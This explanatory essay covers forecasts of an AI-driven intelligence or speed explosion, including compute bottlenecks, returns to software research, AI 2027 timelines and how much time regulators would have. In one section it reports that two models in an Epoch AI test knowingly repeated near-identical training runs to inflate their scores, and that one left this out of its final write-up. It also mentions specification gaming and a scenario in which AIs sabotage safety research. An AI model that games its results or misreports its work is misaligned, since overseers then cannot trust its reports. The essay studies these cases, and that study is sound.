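The second model has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of what the company used for training. They based this on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, the assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of their equation, so it's not very impressive that the model accounts for 98% of the variation.

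The analysis gave similar results with different subsets of the data, but a different way of calculating the price of computing lowered σ in the baseline model to 0.89. Because this is below 1, the pace of progress would have a ceiling, though with equal weights that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace.

### Arguments for a higher ceiling

Tom Davidson of Forethought gave several reasons to doubt a low ceiling on the speedup in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He knew of estimates from the wider economy that put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap the speedup somewhere between 2 and 100 times. But economists usually get such estimates from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula on a 900-fold increase.

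Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because businesses find new ways to use what they have plenty of. Davidson suggests that fast AIs could reorganize research in days or weeks, where people would take years. This is a good reason to expect σ to rise after automation, although the AIs would probably need experiments to find the best new way of working.

Another gap in the data is that economists measure what happens when a business hires more workers, not when its workers think faster or become more talented. Whitfill and Wu's data have the same limitation because they count employees. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. If talent makes that much difference with the same chips, low ceilings on the speedup look less plausible. But the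 survey reports only eight people's guesses, and it asked about talent rather than speed.

Davidson next argues that researchers need experiments, and that computing power is only a means to run them. If better algorithms halve the cost of training a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close to the size of the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of those. Davidson replies that the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

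That reply is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most algorithmic progress came from ideas that help mainly at large scale. Progress may have continued despite fewer experiments because the experiments were getting bigger. Such progress wouldn't continue with a fixed supply of chips.

Davidson also argues that AI companies need only one way around the bottleneck, such as small experiments, better software around existing models, or training data that the models generate themselves. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that limited computing power probably wouldn't stop an acceleration in its early stages. In the table above, those values give speedups of 10 and 30 times for the same 900-fold increase in thinking, so the difference isn't negligible even early on.

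Greenblatt used the argument behind his slow-thinking aliens to criticize the formula. If the only person working on AI were Bob, an average employee who thinks ten times more slowly than other people, Bob could use the formula to conclude that even billions of superintelligent researchers would advance AI only about four times faster than he does. Real companies already advance AI far faster than that. The same objection applies to computing power, because researchers whose only computer was a man with an abacus could use the formula to conclude that modern chips would hardly help them.

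Greenblatt also estimated that the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold over 13 years, while human labor had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. A strict formula implies that one of them should have become a severe bottleneck. It also implies that companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on computing as chips got cheaper, but that share grew.

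Davidson found this convincing against the simple version of the formula, but less so against the version that counts large experiments. The number of large experiments hasn't grown anywhere near 100-million-fold, and companies have had to spend more on computing just to keep it from falling. He also thought Bob wouldn't ask for more chips, because he couldn't keep up with the ones he had, whereas researchers at AI companies ask for more all the time. The same companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, so neither input seems useless at the moment.

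Greenblatt's argument is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of 2 or 4 that comes only from the formula. But it doesn't show that the real ceiling is high, because Bob mainly lacks thinking time, whereas today's researchers clearly lack computing power as well.

In a survey in OpenAI's report, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. In a separate question, they said they would give up a median of 40% of its staff. They evidently get a lot of useful work from the agents. But they might give the same answers whether σ was high or low, since the survey didn't ask what they would do with hundreds of times as many agents as they have now.

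### When the researcher lacks the skill

All these estimates assume that the AIs are as good at research as the people they replace. Epoch AI tested part of this assumption in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method of post-training, the later stage of training in which a model improves at particular tasks. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the published method.

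Neither model came close. By a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from outside the rules, 15% remained, and Sol seemed to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models had also used computing power to repeat nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol didn't mention the repeated runs in its final write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. The two models used scarce experiments to make their results look better, whereas some of Forethought's interviewees had expected AI researchers to get more out of each experiment. People then had to check everything, which added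 another wait.

Owen and Bye also report results for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method in training. Astra did best, using a partial version of that method. Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either, even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as coming up with one.

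If Sol had thought ten times faster, it would have used up its 3,000 GPU-hours sooner and probably reached much the same result. The test covers only one problem, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. Still, the test shows that speed helps much less when experiments need a lot of compute and the researcher doesn't choose them well.

Models do better when experiments take little compute. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition program as quickly as possible, where one training run takes about two seconds. Fable 5 improved on the best existing solution, while two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, mostly shortened the training schedule of an older solution. At that speed, a model can try about 1,800 versions in an hour and keep whatever works. If each run took 50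 GPU-hours, the budget in Epoch's test would allow only 60 runs.

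## How long from human-level AI to much faster systems

If an AI designed the processors it runs on, each faster processor would speed up its work on the next one. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) calls this feedback loop a *speed explosion*. Under the paper's simplest assumptions, vastly faster AI would follow human-level AI within four years.

### The speed explosion

Chalmers takes the argument from a 1985 article by Solomonoff and a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that equally capable AIs then take over the job. Their first doubling also takes two years. After that they run twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one year, and the next into six months. The total time is

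2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs would be 1,024 times as fast as at the start. The end point would be 34 hours away, and the eleventh doubling would take half of that time.

Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed. He thinks the loop could still increase speed a great deal, because human brains are probably far from the physical limits on information processing. Yudkowsky later marked his essay obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

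The sum also assumes that a new chip exists as soon as somebody has designed it. If manufacturing adds a year to every cycle, the dates change completely:

| Doubling | Design time | Speed afterwards | Date with instant manufacture | Date with a year of manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 times | year 2 | year 3 |
| 2 | 1 year | 4 times | year 3 | year 5 |
| 3 | 6 months | 8 times | year 3.5 | year 6.5 |
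| 4 | 3 months | 16 times | year 3.75 | year 7.75 |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 1,024 times | just before year 4 | year 14 |

The last column has no end point because each doubling takes at least a year, however fast the designers think. Speed therefore grows exponentially but doesn't become infinite in a finite time. Human engineers would need three years per doubling, two for design and one for manufacture, so the AIs end up completing doublings three times as fast as the humans. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a project that spends a third of its time waiting.

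Any fixed delay removes the end point, but its length still strongly affects how quickly speed increases. If manufacturing took three months, ten doublings would take six and a half years, and speed would then keep doubling about every three months.

In his 2012 paper on whether intelligence can explode, Marcus Hutter considered how a speed explosion would seem to those inside it. If a whole society of software minds sped up along with their virtual world, their conversations and working days would feel as long as before, and only the outside world would seem to slow down. In Chalmers's example, every design cycle would feel like two years to the designers, including the one that took 1.4 days of outside time.

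The designers would notice how slow a chip factory is, because it is part of the outside world and doesn't speed up with them. By the tenth cycle they would be running at 512 times their original speed, so a year of manufacturing would feel like 512 years.

Chalmers treats the speed explosion as logically independent of an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of AI designs a more intelligent one. To combine them, he supposes that each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, the AIs would be over a thousand times faster but only 2.6 times more intelligent, if intelligence could be measured on such a scale.

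### When software improves software

A company can avoid waiting for a chip factory by improving its software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assuming that AI does all the research at an AI company while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

Better software gives the company more or better AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up progress. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. The *returns parameter*, *r*, measures which of these effects is stronger. It is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Software counts as doubled when the company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI has improved in another equally useful way, such as by thinking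 faster.

If *r* is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so the time per doubling stays the same. If *r* is 2, the required research grows 1.4-fold while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If *r* is 0.5, the required research grows fourfold, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year and nothing is lost by working in parallel.

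| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

So progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. With *r* at 2, the times add up to about three and a half years, so the model again has an end point. This pattern holds only until software reaches some limit.

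To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the research effort behind it had grown. By one estimate, the training efficiency of language models doubled every eight months. By another, the cost of running a model of a given ability halved about every four months, though that figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on six months for both. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put *r* above 1.

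Training may interrupt the loop, since each new generation of AI can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. This helps, but developers can't also use those same gains to make the model more capable.

### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a fuller model in August 2025, also for Forethought. It starts from the same scenario as Forethought's interviews, with 30 AIs at 30 times human speed for each researcher. Computing power stays fixed from then on, and the company never pauses to let people understand what its AIs have done or check that it is safe. The results depend mainly on three numbers:

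| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns parameter *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speedup comes partly from surveys of researchers and partly from a simple formula. In the formula, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster, and having researchers who think 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times faster, for a combined 15-fold speedup. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AIs may already have found the easiest improvements by then. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and computing power, which is at the optimistic end of Davidson's range.

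Davidson and Houlden reached the median for *r* by adjusting a figure from image recognition, where training efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They doubled this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines on which new ideas might work, and finally to 1.2 because returns would probably get worse over time.

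Some of these steps are close to guesses, and 1.2 is not far above the threshold. Without the doubling for capability, the result would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges. More than three years' worth of AI progress happened in less than a year in about 60% of runs, and more than ten years' worth did in about 20%. They also give about a 40% chance that three years' worth of progress would take four months or less.

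The two results differ so much because they require software to advance at very different speeds. Davidson and Houlden assume that better software produced half of recent AI progress and more computing power the other half. Software alone therefore has to advance six times as fast as usual to deliver three years of progress in one year. An eightfold initial speedup is enough for that, even if progress never accelerates further. Ten years of progress in one year requires software to advance 20 times as fast on average, so in most cases progress would have to keep accelerating for some time.

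In the median case, progress accelerates only slightly, with each doubling at first taking about 3% less time than the one before. The model also reduces *r* steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so a starting value of 1.2 falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to those limits, or less than two years' worth of progress. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial speedup, and the researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about that by a factor of ten.

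Much of this progress wouldn't make individual AIs think faster. Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's estimate of what a company might gain from six years of progress, or a million-fold increase in effective computing power. It could run 1,000 times as many copies, each significantly more capable but only four times as fast, going from 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times. That fourfold gain in serial speed is smaller than the gain from moving GPT-5.6 Sol to Cerebras chips.

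### Is the loop already strong enough?

Davidson and Houlden start from a world where AI has taken over all AI research. Two papers from autumn 2026 use data from before that point. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small improvement in AI must help researchers before progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must then roughly double the effective research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

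The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. In 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if they were right, the gain averages only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit, but also that the gain per point is rising. The recent gain per point could therefore be higher than the average, so the calculation doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

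They also describe how a promising acceleration could run out. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that stage free, the total cost would fall by half. AI could produce a burst of progress this way, but further progress would then depend on people improving the other stage.

The benefits might also be limited to work that can be checked quickly and objectively, such as programming and mathematics. AI could keep getting better at optimizing algorithms while improving slowly at messier jobs, so an intelligence explosion inside an AI company might at first have little effect on the wider economy.

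### AI that only becomes faster or cheaper

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the usual models treat AI progress as a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Vinge raised a similar doubt when he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would ever reach human insight.

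Tadepalli therefore separates improvements in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in *efficiency*, how much work AI gets out of a given amount of computing power on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. The company's AI workforce doesn't grow if only capability improves, because the same computing power has to be spread over more tasks.

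The limit on efficiency has a simple formula. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited efficiency, total research capacity can rise to at most

(1 − α)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>

times what the human researchers could do alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, for which Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about 6 times. At 90% it is about 370 times. If no task could make up for a shortage of another, σ would be zero and the limits would be only 2 and 10 times, as in Amdahl's law.

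An AI that becomes faster or cheaper without learning to do new tasks could speed up research considerably, but the gains would level off. Greater speed may not mean greater efficiency. A company that speeds up its model by serving fewer requests at once gets less work out of each chip, so its AI workforce becomes faster but smaller.

For now, Tadepalli's data suggest that capability is improving quickly enough, but efficiency may not be. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Tadepalli uses these measurements, which show that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

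He calculates a version of *r* for each kind of improvement, and both must exceed 1. His baseline estimates are 3.45 for capability, even after he removes the part that came from more computing power, and only 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is close to 1 because the work AI does per unit of computing grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers grew almost as fast.

When Tadepalli varied his inputs within the ranges of published estimates, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. It mainly shows how strongly the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage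 of it would stall an explosion.

### The dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes one specific sequence of events. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, summarized it in *50* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast. In early 2026, AI makes AI software progress 1.5 times faster. In early 2027, it comes close to automating all programming. About a year later, it reaches *superintelligence*, which he defines as AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. AI then expands its reach in the physical world during 2028 by building robots that build more robots.

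*AI 2027* assumes that a leading company's AIs will think about 50 times faster than people by the end of 2027 and will eventually speed up research 2,000-fold. Faster thinking accounts for only a small part of that speedup, and the rest would have to come from the number of AIs and much better research judgment. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their model gives a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the one *AI 2027* treats as typical.

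When they announced the scenario, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and co-author Lifland called themselves "highly uncertain" about its dates. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started writing, but it had moved later by the time they published. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030.

The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts for the full automation of programming, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put this milestone three to five years later than its earlier models did, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

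The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in its next update, in the summer of 2026. It judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, AI would automate programming in mid-2027, and superintelligence would follow 16 months later, rather than one year later as in the scenario.

A second calculation in the update uses the speedup that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers are twice as fast with AI and would be 20 times as fast at the point of full automation. He expects the speedup minus 1 to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which would put full automation in spring 2028.

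A third method, which extrapolates AI companies' revenue, gives a similar date. Kokotajlo finds the agreement encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent because the same few people chose the inputs for all of them.

The earlier version of the model relied on how quickly the tasks that AI can complete were getting longer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, criticized the earlier version because changing one assumption about that trend could move its forecast for the automation of programming from 2028 to 2049. The added methods partly answer this criticism because they don't depend on the trend.

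The summer update also somewhat lengthened the period after programming is automated. The model now includes the time needed to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast explosions less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland both forecast a shorter period than the model does, in Lifland's case mainly because the model doesn't let AI speed up the design and production of hardware. A third forecaster worried about unknown steps that have to happen in order, so he gave each of his simulations a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for this period. All these forecasts assume that companies move as fast as is technically possible and that no government slows them down.

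### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. Ideas usually get harder to find, and rapid growth tends to run into bottlenecks and physical limits. Exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess and weather prediction. He thinks the claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate is unusual enough to need much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

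One of his examples is the computer chip. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

But this isn't enough to stop Chalmers's speed explosion. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the four decades that the economists studied, so an 18-fold increase in research means that each doubling took about 15% more research than the last. If designers became twice as fast after each doubling, each cycle would take 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and the whole series would end after about four years and eight months instead of four years. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if each doubling takes at least twice as much research as the last.

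The general reply is that *r* already includes diminishing returns. Ideas have become harder to find in nearly every field, but an explosion depends on how quickly that happens compared with how much the improvements help. Historical growth doesn't settle this, because better chips and algorithms didn't add researchers in the past.

The same answer applies to the linear improvements Thorstad describes. A tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index whether the starting point is high or low, but a few points could still matter a lot if each one makes researchers much more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the productivity gain per point has so far been too small.

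Some of the evidence favors Thorstad. Tadepalli's list of published estimates includes an *r* of 0.83 for computer chess, which would mean progress slows down. Bottlenecks are also a more serious problem for the speed explosion than scarce ideas, because adding just one year of manufacturing to each cycle removes the end point.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is reasonable for claims that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. It is a weaker objection to Davidson and Houlden's main forecast that software improvements will probably compress three years of progress into one and then run into limits. Such progress would be dramatic, but the forecast doesn't require growth to accelerate for long.

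### Is there one interval to measure?

These forecasts seem to disagree about how long the change will take, but they measure different things.

| Forecast | Start | End | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's speed explosion | AIs that match human chip designers | no limit on speed | 4 years if manufacturing takes no time |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research, with 30 copies per person at 30 times human speed | three more years' worth of AI progress | under a year, with a probability of about 60% |
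| *AI 2027* | AI automates programming | superintelligence | about a year |

Only the speed explosion begins with AIs that think at human speed. Davidson and Houlden start with AIs that have a 30-fold speed advantage, and *AI 2027* also starts with fast AIs. Both forecasts are mostly about how quickly AI becomes more capable.

Language models are more likely to exceed human speed before they match human ability than after. In 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote about three times as fast as Steinhardt's estimate of human thought, but it could do few professional jobs on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol can write 90 times as fast as that estimate, yet it failed to match human researchers in Epoch AI's test. Once such a model learns a new task, it may do it faster than a person from the first day, with no delay between matching human ability and exceeding human speed.

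The first AI to reach a new level may be slow or expensive, because it needs long reasoning or many attempts. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for their proof about fluid motion. At the $50 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra's standard service, that output would have cost $6.5 million, though the internal model's real cost could be quite different. If better algorithms cut the cost threefold each year, which is the conservative estimate by Genewein and colleagues, a similar proof would cost about $65,000 after a little over four years.

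The interval between human-level AI and much faster AI therefore differs by task. For some tasks it has already passed, and for others it will begin when somebody first gets an expensive system to work. A company could have AIs that are 50 times faster than people at programming but far slower at something they have to learn from long experiments.

Whole brain emulation is the only case where the interval is clear. The first emulation would have all of a person's abilities at a particular speed, and Hanson expects its cost to rise in proportion to speed. If it initially ran at human speed and the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, the same budget would make it 10 times faster after about seven years and 1,000 times faster after 20. An owner could also reach those speeds immediately by paying 10 or 1,000 times as much.

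### Time for people to respond

If AI progress accelerates, Cunningham and colleagues expect laws, regulators and democratic procedures to lag behind, and developers to have less time to put safeguards in place. Small leads could also turn into large differences in power. A company three months ahead of its rivals has a modest advantage today, but if AI were advancing ten times faster, that lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

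A software explosion would make some existing regulatory plans less useful. Many proposals call for tracking large collections of chips, or for safety tests on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Eth and Davidson point out that better software could make a model dangerous even if its training stays below such a threshold. They recommend that governments also monitor AI companies' research and test the strongest systems the companies use internally. They want companies to have safeguards ready before automating AI research, because there may be no time to develop them afterwards.

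In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company finds signs that its AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down while a Chinese project is only months behind. If the committee deliberates for a week, AIs that think 50 times faster than people have almost a year of subjective time. A three-month pause gives them more than 12 years if they keep running.

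People would have to use the pause well, and the AIs might help or hinder them. In the scenario's hopeful ending, the company slows down and switches to a safer design. It has too little time to be confident that the design works, and is lucky that it does. Lifland said on AXRP that the authors tried to write an ending with a much longer slowdown but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic.

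The pace still depends partly on human choices. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and governments could intervene much more directly. A required safety review would add a fixed delay to each generation of AI, like the year of manufacturing in the speed explosion. If every generation needed three months of human review before it could design the next one, there could be at most four generations a year, no matter how fast the AIs think. For this to work, the rule would have to cover the systems that companies use internally, and rival developers would have to follow it too.
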